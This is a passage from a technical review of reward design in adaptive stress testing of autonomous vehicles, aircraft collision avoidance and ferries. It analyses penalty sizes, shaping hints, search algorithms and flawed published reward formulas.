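Solvers that update their estimates before a run ends can benefit more. Bahrpeyma cites a 2003 result by Wiewiora for Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how good each action is in each state. Under common rules for picking actions, a learner with these hints behaves like one without hints that initially estimates the value of every action in state s as Φ(s). A good potential therefore speeds up learning and a bad one slows it down, but neither changes the optimum. The effect of hints is less predictable with deep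 networks. Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding a constant to the potential improved deep reinforcement learning, although in theory it makes no difference.

### Hints that don't come from a potential

Some useful hints, such as a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, aren't differences of a potential. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues published a general method for converting hints into that form in 2015, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can alter the best policy. They proposed fading the hint out by the end of training. In stress testing, that means lowering η to zero. This restores the correct reward, but the solver may by then have settled on a failure that the hint favoured.

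Another approach, which Bahrpeyma describes, is a 2024 method called Generalized Reward Matching that subtracts every bonus again by the end of the episode. The hints here are penalties, so for the two collisions above with η = 0.2, the method would add back 4 to the likelier one and 1 to the rarer one, returning their totals to −5 and −7. If h is never negative, the engineer can add the penalties back for failures only. Safe runs then keep their extra penalty, which can't make any of them optimal.

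The 2025 method corrects each hint using the learner's estimates of the original reward and the bonus, so an action that looks worse under the original reward never becomes the better choice. According to Bahrpeyma, the method kept the benefit of a novelty bonus in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where earlier corrections did no better than exploring without a bonus. The method seems poorly suited to the start of a stress test, because the learner's estimates favour likely disturbances before the first failure, and the correction could remove the hint that would have led to a failure.

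Engineers can also revise a potential during training. The hint is then γ times the new potential of s′ minus the old potential of s, and the sum still telescopes. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to improve its potential throughout training.

### The reward in the ship study

Sitorus and colleagues largely replace the likelihood with hints. They start from the standard reward but swap its log-likelihood for other terms, which they average over the two target ships.

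| Term | When it applies | Can it reorder failures? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The ship under test collides or strays from its route for too long | No |
| Logarithmic distance penalty | The run ends without a failure | No |
| Smoothness penalty | A waypoint choice that doesn't end the run | Yes |
| Interception bonus | The same, if the target ship can still intercept | Yes |
| Passing penalty | The same, if it no longer can | Yes |

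The logarithmic penalty is −log(1 + d − D) times a coefficient, where d is the final separation and D is the separation that counts as a collision. If distances are in metres and the coefficient is 1, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.69 when a ship ends 1 metre outside the threshold, by 6.9 at 1,000 metres, and by 7.6 at 2,000 metres. It therefore distinguishes near misses from each other much better than distant ones. Because it uses only the final separation, a target ship that passes very close and ends 2 kilometres away gets the same penalty as one that ends there without ever having been closer. The passing penalty partly makes up for this by using the closest approach so far.

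However, the passing penalty can lower the return of a failure. If one target ship passes without colliding and the other later collides, the return for that failure still includes the first ship's penalties.

The interception bonus rewards a target ship for heading towards the point where it would meet the ship under test. The bonus is largest for a perfectly aimed waypoint, and its weight falls from 1 when the target ship has used one waypoint to 0.2 when it has used five. The bonus is never subtracted later, so a failure that takes more waypoints can earn more. With one target ship and all coefficients set to 1, a collision after two perfectly aimed and smooth choices earns 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. A collision after four perfectly aimed choices earns 2.8 before any smoothness penalty. If each of those four choices changes direction by half the permitted maximum, the penalty is 0.5 and the total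 is 2.3, so the more erratic collision still earns more. Safe runs can also earn the bonus, which reduces the advantage of colliding.

The results suggest that, in practice, a policy with a higher return can cause fewer failures. In the first training runs, the memoryless policy had a very slightly higher mean reward than the recurrent one, but it caused collisions in 58 of 100 traffic cases, compared with 68 for the recurrent policy. This is weak evidence because the reward curves average over training episodes and the collision counts come from a single set of 100 scenarios for each policy.

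Maximising this reward no longer maximises the likelihood of the disturbances. Only the smoothness term corresponds to a probability density, and it leaves out the distance to the next waypoint, which the policy also chooses. The best trajectory under this reward is a well-aimed and fairly smooth approach, which need not be a most likely failure. Sitorus and colleagues wanted plausible trajectories that end in collisions, and the reward may work well for that.

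A search for the most likely failure could instead score the direction and distance of each waypoint by their log-likelihood under a model of real traffic. The guidance could come from a potential, such as −β times the predicted distance at closest approach, which can be calculated from the ships' positions and velocities. The search would then be rewarded for a turn onto a collision course and penalized by the same amount for a turn away. The potential would have to be zero for both kinds of failure, including runs in which the ship under test only strays from its route.

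### Searching without hints

For some systems, nobody knows how to measure progress towards a failure, so Koren and Kochenderfer left the reward without hints and changed the solver. They adapted the Go-Explore algorithm, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues developed for video games with rare rewards (*Go-Explore*, 2019). It stores the situations it has reached, returns to a promising one without exploring on the way, and explores from there. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to complete several sub-tasks before scoring, the algorithm earned over 43,000 points without knowledge of the game, almost four times the previous best.

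The original algorithm stores situations in "cells" that it labels with a compressed version of the game's state. A black-box simulator doesn't reveal its state, so Koren and Kochenderfer labelled each cell with the step number and the rounded value of the latest disturbance. To return to a cell, the solver replays the disturbances that led there. It picks cells at random, with a preference for those that it has rarely visited and those with a high estimated return. (The published formula multiplies by that estimate, which is negative under this reward, so an implementation has to make the values positive before turning them into probabilities.)

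These labels can merge very different situations. Suppose a pedestrian sped up early in one run and held course in another, and neither run has a disturbance at step 20. The two runs then share a cell, which keeps only the history with the better score. If the score is the reward so far, the cell keeps the run where the pedestrian held course, even if the other run was closer to a collision. The search can therefore favour likely disturbances again, although this doesn't change which trajectory is optimal.

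Once Go-Explore has found a failure, a second phase improves it with the backward algorithm. A neural network first trains from the last step of the failing trajectory, then from the step before it, and so on back to the start. In the original version, training stays at each step until the network does at least as well as the known trajectory. Koren and Kochenderfer gave each step a small fixed amount of training, so they knew in advance how much training the whole phase would need.

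They compared three solvers in three versions of the crosswalk scene, with 100 iterations for each solver.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's distance from the centre of the car's lane | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Miss-distance hint | yes | no | no |
| Maximum length | 50 steps of 0.1 s | 50 steps of 0.1 s | 100 steps of 0.05 s |
| Deep reinforcement learning | likeliest failure | no failure | no failure |
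| Tree search | failure | likeliest failure | no failure |
| Go-Explore | least likely failure | failure | only failure found |

Go-Explore was the only solver that found failures in all three scenes, but when another solver also found one, Go-Explore's was less likely. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the hint, because the pedestrian's starting point also changed between the easy and medium scenes. In the easy scene, average behaviour already leads to a collision. Deep reinforcement learning might have struggled in the medium scene even with a hint. The comparison between the medium and hard scenes is cleaner, because only the time step and the number of steps changed, and that was enough to stop the tree search from finding a failure.

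The backward algorithm improved every failure the solvers found. In the easy scene, it brought the tree search and deep reinforcement learning results very close to the best possible return of 0. Go-Explore's improved failure still ranked below the one deep reinforcement learning had found without the backward algorithm. Part of the improvement may come from extra computation, since the backward algorithm used batches ten times as large. Koren (2021), in *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, claims only that the algorithm can "often" make a failure more likely.

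The backward algorithm starts from a known failure, so it needs a hint much less. An engineer can find a first failure with any per-step hint that works, then set η to zero and use the backward algorithm to search for a more likely failure under the correct reward.

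## How are the penalty and the weights chosen?

Published values of the no-failure penalty α and the miss-distance weight β are mostly round numbers, and some studies copied them from earlier studies. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *A novel framework for adaptive stress testing of autonomous vehicles*, tested driving software among 40 vehicles on a four-lane road, but took both values from studies of pedestrians at a crosswalk. Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel, in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, tested a small passenger ferry and gave a rule for the failure reward R_E instead of a number.

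| Task | α | β | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk, Koren and colleagues, 2018 | 10,000 | 1,000 | α stands in for an infinite penalty; β speeds up convergence |
| Cart-pole, Koren and colleagues, 2020 | 10,000 | 1,000 | β pushes the system closer to failure |
| Crosswalk, Koren and colleagues, 2020 (signs corrected) | 100,000 | 10,000 | β brings the pedestrian close to the car early in training |
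| Aircraft, as listed by Koren and colleagues, 2020 | infinite | none | none specific to aircraft |
| Aircraft, as described by Lee and colleagues | no value; R_E instead | 1 | the miss distance separates better safe runs from worse ones |
| Taxiing aircraft, Julian and colleagues, 2020 | "very large" | "very large" | the search should find a failure before it improves the likelihood |
| Four-lane road, Trinh and colleagues, 2024 | 10,000 | 1,000 | same as in earlier work |
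| Ferry, Vatle and colleagues | no value; R_E instead | 1 | R_E should outweigh "the maximum cumulative unlikeliness" |

The two aircraft rows disagree about hints, since the 2020 formulation matches the original definition of the reward and not the experiments.

None of these papers compares different values of the penalty α, although Koren and colleagues tried several settings for their solvers in 2018. Where a paper gives both α and β, α is ten times β. But β multiplies a distance in metres in the crosswalk task and a normalised distance in the cart-pole task, so the same pair of values gives the miss distance a different importance in each.

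Copied values can also have a different effect when other settings change. Trinh and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.8, while the 2018 crosswalk study used 0.99, so a penalty of 10,000 that is 41 steps away is discounted to about 1 instead of about 6,600.

The ferry rule is hard to apply literally, because the sensor noise is Gaussian and the unlikeliness of a run therefore has no maximum. An engineer could set a limit of 3 standard deviations for each disturbance, which costs at most 4.5 units of log-likelihood compared with no disturbance. With three disturbances per step and 100 steps, the total is 1,350. A gap of that size would rank every failure within the limit above an undisturbed safe run, which is more than the reward needs to have the right best trajectory. (One of the two printed ferry rewards also has an "or" where it needs an "and". As printed, it would charge the miss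 distance at every step and never use the likelihood.)

### When the gap is too small

If the gap is below the threshold, a search can find a failure and still return a safe run, and nothing in its output shows that it found the failure.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. For the other 82, they say either no such collision was reachable or the search failed to find one. A third possibility is that the search found one, but a safe run had a higher reward.

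The chance that a safe run outranks a failure depends on the units used for miss distance. Safe runs have a miss distance of at least 100 feet. With R_E = 0, a safe run can therefore outrank the failure in the encounter with a log-likelihood of −39.8 only if its own log-likelihood is above about +60. In metres, the smallest miss distance is about 30.5, and at that distance a log-likelihood above about −9.3 would be enough. Storing failures separately would rule out outranking as an explanation.

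### Before the first failure

Raising α doesn't help a solver find its first failure. Until then, every run is safe and receives the same penalty α, so only the miss distance and any per-step hints can help the solver tell a promising run from a poor one. Julian and colleagues recommend very large values for both α and β, but only β provides guidance at this stage.

In the toy crosswalk, the near miss B is 2.5 metres closer to a collision than the uneventful run A, but its log-likelihood is lower by 2.19. B therefore gets the higher reward if β is above about 0.87. With the β of 1,000 from the 2018 study, ending one centimetre closer raises the reward as much as 10 units of log-likelihood, so the solver would choose disturbances that are 22,000 times less likely if they brought the run one centimetre closer to a collision. The large β doesn't affect the ranking of failures, but until the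 solver finds its first failure, it searches almost entirely for small distances.

The distance therefore has to measure progress towards a collision well. When there are several other vessels, Vatle and colleagues use their average distance from the ferry. If one vessel is 10 metres away and another is 200, the average is 105. A run with both vessels 80 metres away has an average of 80 and earns a higher reward, even though neither vessel is close to a collision. Using the distance to the nearest vessel would avoid this.

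### When the gap is too large

In a deterministic simulator, a larger penalty never makes the wrong trajectory optimal, but it can make the optimal one harder to learn because solvers work with averages and estimates of the return.

Suppose that one choice of disturbance leads to failures with a log-likelihood of −10 and a second leads to failures with −12, so failures through the first are e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. The solver tries each choice 100 times, varying the later disturbances at random. By luck, 50 runs fail after the first choice and 51 after the second. For simplicity, assume each safe run has a return of −α.

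| | α = 20 | α = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average return, failures at −10 (50 of 100 runs) | −15.0 | −5,005 |
| Average return, failures at −12 (51 of 100 runs) | −15.9 | −4,906 |
| Choice that looks better | failures at −10 | failures at −12 |

When α is 10,000, one lucky failure among 100 runs counts about fifty times as much as the difference in likelihood. A neural network that predicts returns has a similar problem, because a 1% error in a prediction of −10,000 is 100 units.

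The penalty also adds noise to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network according to the returns in a batch of runs. If half the runs incur it, a penalty of 10,000 gives the returns a standard deviation of about 5,000, and the solver would need about 6 million runs to estimate the average return with a standard error of 2. With a penalty of 20, the standard deviation from this source is about 10, and 25 runs give the same standard error.

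Koren and colleagues used batches of 4,000 and found that smaller ones produced too much variance. They don't say how much of that variance came from the penalty. Many policy-gradient programs divide the returns in a batch by their standard deviation. This doesn't solve the problem, because a difference of 2 between two returns shrinks to 0.0004, while a failure and a safe run differ by about 2 after the division.

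A large penalty can also push a policy towards more certain but less likely failures when the solver's policy is random, just as it does when the simulator is partly random. The policy in the 2018 study draws each disturbance from a Gaussian, so if the car only just touches the pedestrian in the most likely failure, some draws will miss. The effect shrinks if the policy becomes less random during training.

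These problems ease once almost every run fails, because the returns in a batch then differ mainly in how likely each run is. That may be why deep reinforcement learning found collisions with higher likelihood than the tree search did in 2018, despite the large penalty. The tree search of Lee and colleagues keeps trying new disturbances at random, so it still produces safe runs. In the ferry study, which used NASA's software for the method, only 8% to 9% of 50,000 runs ended in failure.

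Tree search has another setting that depends on the size of the rewards. It picks the choice x with the highest value of

Q(x) + c√(log N / n)

where Q(x) is the average return after choosing x, N is the number of visits to the current state, and n is the number of times the search has chosen x there. The second term favours choices that the search has rarely tried, and the exploration constant c sets its strength. Lee and colleagues used c = 100 and 2,000 iterations, in a task where miss distances in feet run into the hundreds.

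With a constant of 100, a choice that the search has tried once gets a bonus of 276 after 2,000 visits. If α is 10,000 and that one run ended safely, the bonus is too small to bring the search back while another choice has an average near −40, so the search may abandon a choice that leads to the most likely failure. If α is 20, the same constant makes the bonus too large. The bonus is 62 after 20 tries and 44 after 40, a difference nearly as large as the whole penalty, so the search spreads its runs almost evenly and makes little use of the results of earlier runs.

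Lee and colleagues limit the damage from abandoned choices by adding new ones as the search continues. Their settings allow about 320 choices at the starting state after 2,000 visits. (The formula for this limit has its own parameter called α, set to 0.85, which has nothing to do with the penalty.)

The 2018 penalty was much larger than the check on the reward gap requires. Even for the least likely collision that study found, which had a return of −161, a penalty of 162 would have been enough without discounting, and about 440 would have been enough with the study's discount factor and 100 steps.

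Some studies of vehicle testing use much smaller rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) scales its reward terms to between 0 and 1, except that a collision sets the time-to-collision term to 10. The scaling keeps the terms comparable, but the collision reward equals only ten steps at the maximum ordinary reward. If a collision ends the run, an adversary might earn more by staying dangerously close than by colliding. Whether 10 is large enough depends on the length of the run and the discount factor.

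### Studies that varied the weights

A few studies have varied other parts of the reward and measured the effect on behaviour. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, trained a driving policy to obstruct the vehicle under test. Their reward has no likelihood term. It weights obstruction by the sine of an angle between 0° and 90°, and the policy's own progress by the cosine. They trained the policy on five angles and gave it the angle as an input.

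The table shows how often the same rule-based driving software completed its trip in three traffic scenes.

| Angle | Obstruction weight ÷ progress weight | Intersection | Highway | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9° | 0.16 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 27° | 0.51 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 45° | 1.0 | 72% | 58% | 92% |
| 63° | 2.0 | 0% | 46% | 82% |
| 81° | 6.3 | 0% | 34% | 84% |

Between 27° and 45°, the reward for a collision also changes from −1 to +1, so the weights alone can't explain the drop in completed trips there. From 45° to 63°, only the weights change, and completed trips fall from 72% to 0% at the intersection but only from 58% to 46% on the highway. The drop at the intersection would make sense if the adversary switches from one best strategy to another once a weight passes a threshold. That threshold seems to depend on the scene, which is a reason not to copy weights between tasks.

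The exact percentages may be unreliable. Guo and colleagues report collisions in 96% of runs in one experiment and 44% in another, both for a different driving policy at the intersection with the angle at 45°. They don't explain this difference, which is as large as many of the effects they attribute to the angle. A study of reward weights should therefore train several policies for each setting.

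Trinh and colleagues tried 11 values from 0 to 1 for a weight λ that balances the safety of the surrounding vehicles against collisions with the car under test. For each value, they compared the resulting types of crash with California's records of autonomous vehicle crashes.

| | Rear-end | Lane change | Other | Distance from California data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 70.6% | 9.5% | 19.8% | 24.9 |
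| λ = 0.5 | 58.1% | 21.8% | 20.0% | 7.4 |
| λ = 0.6 | 60.5% | 19.9% | 19.6% | 10.5 |
| λ = 0.8 | 56.2% | 21.9% | 21.9% | 6.0 |
| λ = 1 | 58.6% | 20.1% | 21.4% | 8.9 |
| California | 52.5% | 26.5% | 20.1% as printed | – |

The California shares add up to only 99%. The published distances fit if "other" is 21.07%, so the printed 20.07% is probably a misprint.

Trinh and colleagues chose λ = 0.8 because it gave the smallest distance. The weight clearly matters at the lower end of the range, but the evidence for 0.8 over its neighbours is weak. The distance rises from 7.4 to 10.5 between λ = 0.5 and 0.6 and then falls again, which suggests chance shifts the results by a few points. Matching crash records is also a different goal from finding the most likely failure, because a search guided by the reward could find that failure and still produce an unrealistic mixture of crash types.

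*Identification of Failure Modes in the Collision Avoidance System* (2022) presents four formulations of the search problem for the ferry, because most of the first failures found were not the ferry's fault. These formulations change which failures the search should prefer, so they don't show how large the penalty should be. A direct test of the penalty α would run several searches at each of several values, keep the system, disturbance model and solver fixed, and compare the likelihoods of the best failures.

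### A procedure for setting the penalty

Without such a test, an engineer can use the check on the reward gap to choose a penalty for each task. The example below uses −½M² as the step reward, R_E = 0 and no discounting.

1. **Bound the scores of safe runs.** Under −½M², the bound U is 0. With log densities, use the bound based on the horizon and the peak density.

2. **Start with a moderate gap.** Estimate the cost of a failure that would still be worth reporting. Eleven disturbances of 3 standard deviations cost 49.5, so a first value of α could be 50.

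3. **Find one failure.** Choose β so that a realistic improvement in the miss distance outweighs its cost in likelihood. If the search finds nothing, change β, the distance measure or the solver, because raising α won't help. A per-step hint can also help here, but remove it afterwards. Store the disturbances of every failure.

4. **Apply the check.** The gap must exceed U − l, where l is the path log-likelihood of the best failure so far. If l is −80, a gap of 50 is not known to be enough, and an undisturbed safe run with a small miss distance could outrank this failure. Raise α to 90 and continue. If the search then finds a failure with l = −30, any gap above 30 passes, and α can come down to 40.

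5. **Rescale the rewards.** Divide every reward, including the penalty, by the same number. Dividing by 10 gives the best failure a return of −3 and leaves the ranking unchanged. For tree search, divide the exploration constant by 10 as well, and the search will make exactly the same choices as before. Rescaling helps a neural network whose settings suit small numbers, but it doesn't change the penalty's size relative to differences in likelihood. Only a smaller gap does that.

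6. **Repeat the search and re-rank the failures.** Run it again with different random seeds, and with the gap at twice its value. If the larger gap leads to worse failures, the penalty is probably interfering with learning. Then pool the failures from all the runs, including those from step 3, and order them by their true path log-likelihood, without penalties, hints or discounting. If the failures differ in length, use the same convention for comparing them throughout.

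## When do researchers change the objective on purpose?

A search can solve the original problem correctly and still return a failure that isn't useful. In the crosswalk scene, the most likely collision may be a pedestrian walking into a car that has already stopped. Several research groups have therefore changed the objective to look for failures that are the car's fault, that differ from one another, that another system would have avoided, that are severe, or that could plausibly happen in real traffic.

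Researchers can express some of these goals within the original problem by changing the failure set E or the disturbance model. The search still looks for the most likely failure, but of a narrower kind, and the condition on the reward gap still applies. Other goals add a new quantity to the return of a failure, so the search has to trade likelihood off against that quantity.

### Failures that are the car's fault

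In 2019, Corso and colleagues criticized the standard reward for leading to failures that the car could not have avoided and for repeatedly finding the same kind of failure. To address the first problem, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them.

Under these rules, a situation is dangerous once two road users are closer than a safe distance both along the road and across it. The car then has to brake at a set minimum rate if the distance along the road became unsafe last, or stop moving sideways if the distance across the road did. Corso and colleagues set the minimum braking rate at 0.7 g and assumed no reaction delay, so a car travelling at 25 miles per hour has to start braking when a pedestrian in its path is 9.1 metres away. When a pedestrian walks into the side of a passing car, the distance across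 the road becomes unsafe last. The car is already driving straight, so it is not to blame under the rules.

Corso and colleagues count a collision as a failure only if the car broke the rules in more than a chosen share of time steps. The first crosswalk study had suggested this kind of restriction a year earlier.

The change keeps the structure of the original problem because the proof of the gap condition doesn't depend on what counts as a failure. Blameless collisions no longer count as failures. In the toy crosswalk, if C is the pedestrian's fault and D is the car's, D becomes the solution. With β = 0, the threshold for α rises from 4.49 to 9.09, so a penalty of 6 is no longer enough. Because blame depends on the whole run, the simulator's state has to include the number of improper steps.

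The printed reward is:

- 0 for a collision that is the car's fault;
- −α − βf at the maximum number of steps T, if no such collision has occurred;
- −M at any earlier step, where M is the Mahalanobis distance of the disturbance.

The second line has the wrong sign for f. Corso and colleagues assume that runs with more improper driving are closer to a collision, so they should receive a smaller penalty. With α = 10,000 and β = 1,000, as in their standard reward, a run with no improper driving gets −10,000 and a run with 20% improper driving gets −10,200. Until the solver finds its first failure, this pushes it towards faultless driving. A penalty of −α − β(1 − f) would match the stated aim and would never exceed −α.

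The other fault is in how the reward handles a blameless collision before step T. The collision isn't in the new failure set and the run hasn't reached T, so the third line scores it as an ordinary step. If the simulation stops there, the run never receives the penalty α. The table shows the effect on the toy crosswalk with α = 10 and β = 0, using log-likelihoods and leaving out the small reward for that one extra step.

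| Trajectory | Reward as printed | Penalty for every other ending |
|---|---|---|
| A (safe, 3 m) | −10.12 | −10.12 |
| B (safe, 0.5 m) | −12.30 | −12.30 |
| C (pedestrian's fault) | −4.61 | −14.61 |
| D (car's fault) | −9.21 | −9.21 |
| Highest return | C | D |

As printed, the reward brings back the collision it was meant to exclude. The formula can also be read to mean that the simulation continues after a blameless collision, because the function that ends a run checks the failure set, which Corso and colleagues changed. The run would then incur the penalty α at step T. But the simulated car would have to drive on through the pedestrian, and any improper driving afterwards could make a blameless collision the car's fault. It is simpler to end the run at every collision and apply the penalty unless the car was to blame.

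Corso and colleagues trained one policy with each reward in the one-pedestrian scene and sampled 1,000 runs from each. With the standard reward, the car was blameless in most collisions. With the new reward, every recorded collision involved some improper driving, and in most of them the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked in front of it. These results suggest that the code didn't have the faults of the printed formula.

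The share f has two weaknesses as a guide for the search. It stays at zero until a collision is imminent, so it is the same for a pedestrian who comes fairly close as for one who stays on the kerb. The ordinary miss distance would distinguish the two, but the new reward leaves it out. The share also depends on the length of the run. Ten improper steps are 25% of a 40-step run but 10% of a 100-step run, so with a limit of 20%, only the shorter run would count as a failure, though the car drove equally badly in both. A limit on the number of improper steps would give both runs the same result.

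### Failures that another system avoids

While ACAS X was under development, the researchers testing it wanted to know where it did worse than TCAS, the system it was meant to replace. In simulations of large sets of encounters, ACAS X had lowered the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54%. An ordinary search for its failures would also return encounters that neither system could resolve.

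Differential adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues developed for this purpose, runs two copies of the simulator side by side. One contains the system under test and the other contains a baseline. Both receive the same seed at every step, so they draw the same disturbances until the two systems behave differently. The reward has these parts:

- R_E if the system under test fails, or −d₁ if it finishes without failing;
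- −R_E if the baseline fails, or +d₂ if it finishes without failing;
- the log-likelihoods of the disturbances in both simulators at every step.

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two miss distances. The goal is a differential failure, in which the system under test fails and the baseline doesn't. Such a run has a return of R_E + d₂ + L₁ + L₂, where L₁ and L₂ are the path log-likelihoods in the two simulators. Because d₂ varies between differential failures, a less likely one can have a higher return if the baseline keeps the aircraft farther apart.

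With distances in feet, this effect can be enormous. In the following example, R_E has its usual value of 0.

| Run | ACAS X | TCAS | L₁ + L₂ | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | fails | misses by 500 ft | −60 | 440 |
| Y | fails | misses by 700 ft | −200 | 500 |
| Z | misses by 150 ft | misses by 900 ft | −50 | 700 |

X is the most likely differential failure, but Y has a higher return despite being about 10⁶¹ times less likely. Z has the highest return, and neither system fails in it. Raising R_E to 300 would give both failures a higher return than Z, but Y would still rank above X.

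The remedy is to treat the two simulators as one, with a failure set that contains only differential failures. Every differential failure then receives the same constant, and every other run receives a penalty, which can still use d₁ to guide the search. If the gap between the constant and the penalty is large enough, the best run is the differential failure with the highest L₁ + L₂.

Before the two systems diverge, that sum includes each disturbance twice, so the penalty for an unlikely turn is twice as large as in an ordinary search. After they diverge, the same seed can produce different disturbances in the two simulators. TCAS may then avoid a collision because its pilots happened to fly differently. An engineer can check for this by replaying the pilots' intended manoeuvres from the ACAS X run in the TCAS simulator.

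The first version of the method, which Lee and colleagues presented at a conference in 2018, stops counting likelihood as soon as either system fails. If ACAS X fails first, the reward does not penalise a very improbable manoeuvre that saves the aircraft in the TCAS simulator. The reward in the later article fixes this by counting the disturbances until both simulations have ended.

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters in each direction and kept the ten runs with the highest return from each. The search took three hours per encounter on one processor.

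| System under test | Baseline | Near mid-air collisions | Starting encounters that produced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise that the search found 39% more collisions for TCAS. The number of starting encounters that led to a collision is a better basis for comparison, because ten runs from one search can be slight variations of each other. That number was 22 for TCAS and 10 for the other system, a ratio of 2.2. If both searches were equally likely to succeed and the starting encounters were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. The counts also measure how often a search succeeded, not how often either system fails in the air.

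The individual encounters were more informative than the totals. ACAS X alerts pilots later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary alerts, which can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In one encounter, an aircraft climbed at more than 80 feet per second while turning, and TCAS resolved the conflict because it gave its instructions earlier. But TCAS had trouble with reversals. In one failure, it told the pilots to cross in altitude, then reversed the instruction shortly before they crossed, which brought the aircraft back together.

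### Failures that differ from each other

The original problem is to find one failure, so its reward does not encourage variety. If an engineer asks for the 25 trajectories with the highest return, many are likely to be near copies of the best one, because with continuous disturbances a tiny change to the best failure usually produces another failure that is almost as likely.

To address their second complaint, Corso and colleagues replaced the constant reward for a failure with a bonus for differing from the best failures found so far. To compare two trajectories, they divide each into the same number of segments, find the centre of each segment, and average the distances between matching centres. The bonus is the average of this measure over those failures, multiplied by a weight κ. (The paper uses γ for the weight, but it is not a discount factor.) The rest of the reward stays the same.

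A failure's return is now its likelihood term plus a bonus equal to κ times its average distance from the earlier failures. The bonus is never negative, so it doesn't reduce the advantage of failing over not failing. But it changes the ranking of failures, and κ sets how much likelihood the search trades for each extra metre of average distance.

The objective also changes during the search, because every new entry in the list of best failures changes the bonus for the next failure. Two failures with the same likelihood and the same shape can therefore have different returns if the search finds them at different times, and no fixed trajectory is optimal throughout. The tree search in this experiment averages returns over many runs, so its averages mix bonuses from different stages. The formula also divides by zero for the first failure, because there is nothing to compare it with, so an implementation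 has to set that bonus separately.

A bonus based on average distance can even reward copies of earlier failures. Suppose the list contains nine nearly identical failures and a tenth that is 3 metres away from them. An exact copy of the tenth has an average distance of 2.7 metres from the ten, so it earns a large bonus. If the bonus were based on the distance to the nearest earlier failure, the copy would earn nothing.

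Corso and colleagues tested the bonus in a scene with two cars, one behind the other, and two pedestrians crossing from opposite sides. They ran the tree search for the same number of iterations with each reward and asked for 25 failures.

| Type of failure | Standard reward | Diversity bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| The car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
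| The second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

In all 25 failures found with the standard reward, the first car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then moved too close to it. The bonus led to ten failures of two other kinds, both of which may point to weaknesses in the driving software. Corso and colleagues don't report how likely these failures were or how much weight they gave the bonus, so it is unknown how much likelihood was given up for the extra variety. The results seem to come from one search per reward, and a second search might give somewhat different counts.

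When engineers know the failure types in advance, they can run a separate search for each one, with E restricted to that type. Each search solves a fixed problem, and the results include the most likely failure of every type. The bonus is more useful for finding types that nobody has thought of. Once engineers find a new type, they can define it as a failure set and search again without the bonus.

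### Severe failures

The standard reward does not depend on how severe a failure is. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* describes a search for failures that are both likely and severe. The search tested software that predicts an aircraft's path from a flight plan. For every turn, the software reports the length of the curve, which should match the length calculated from the turn's angle and radius. A mismatch of more than 10 feet counted as a failure.

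The predictor reads a complete flight plan at once, so running it after every new waypoint would have been expensive. The researchers let the search choose up to 12 waypoints and the wind at each, ran the predictor once at the end, and gave the whole reward there. That change alone is harmless, because the log-likelihoods can be added up at the end just as well as step by step. But the new reward also includes severity:

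- 100 × (log p − d) for a failure;
- log p − d for a run without a failure;
- 0 at every earlier step.

Here p is the probability density of the waypoints and winds, and d is a signed miss distance equal to 100 × log(10 feet / largest mismatch). This distance is positive when the largest mismatch is below 10 feet, zero at 10 feet, and negative above that.

Among failures, the reward ranks trajectories by log p + 100 × log(mismatch / 10 feet). This weights severity so heavily that doubling the mismatch adds 69.3 to the reward, enough to outweigh a 10³⁰-fold drop in likelihood. The trajectory with the highest reward can therefore be far less likely than the most likely failure.

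Multiplying by 100 also has an unintended effect when log p − d is negative, because it makes the reward for a failure a hundred times more negative instead of increasing it. If the printed spreads of the waypoints and winds are standard deviations, log p is at most about −213 for 12 waypoints. The table uses a log p of −220 for every run.

| Largest mismatch | Failure? | d | log p − d | Reward |
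|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ft | no | 69.3 | −289.3 | −289 |
| 20 ft | yes | −69.3 | −150.7 | −15,069 |
| 1,000 ft | yes | −460.5 | 240.5 | 24,052 |

The run without a failure ranks far above the failure with a 20-foot mismatch. In this example, a mismatch has to exceed about 88 feet before a failure outranks the safe run. Adding a constant bonus to every failure, instead of multiplying, would avoid the problem. Moss (2021) presents the same reward in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems* and warns that it may not suit other applications.

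It did little harm in this one, because severe failures were easy to find. Each method had 5,000 runs of the predictor.

| Method | Failures | First failure at run | Largest mismatch (nautical miles, calculated from d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes from a navigation database | 0 | – | – |
| Random sampling | 5 | 128 | 130 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 | 79 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 61 | 159 |

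The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the most promising runs. Adaptive stress testing found by far the most failures, but its worst failure wasn't much worse than the worst of the five that random sampling found. Many of the 4,394 failures occur when two consecutive waypoints are identical or nearly so. Once the search had found such a case, it kept producing variations on it, so the total doesn't represent thousands of separate defects.

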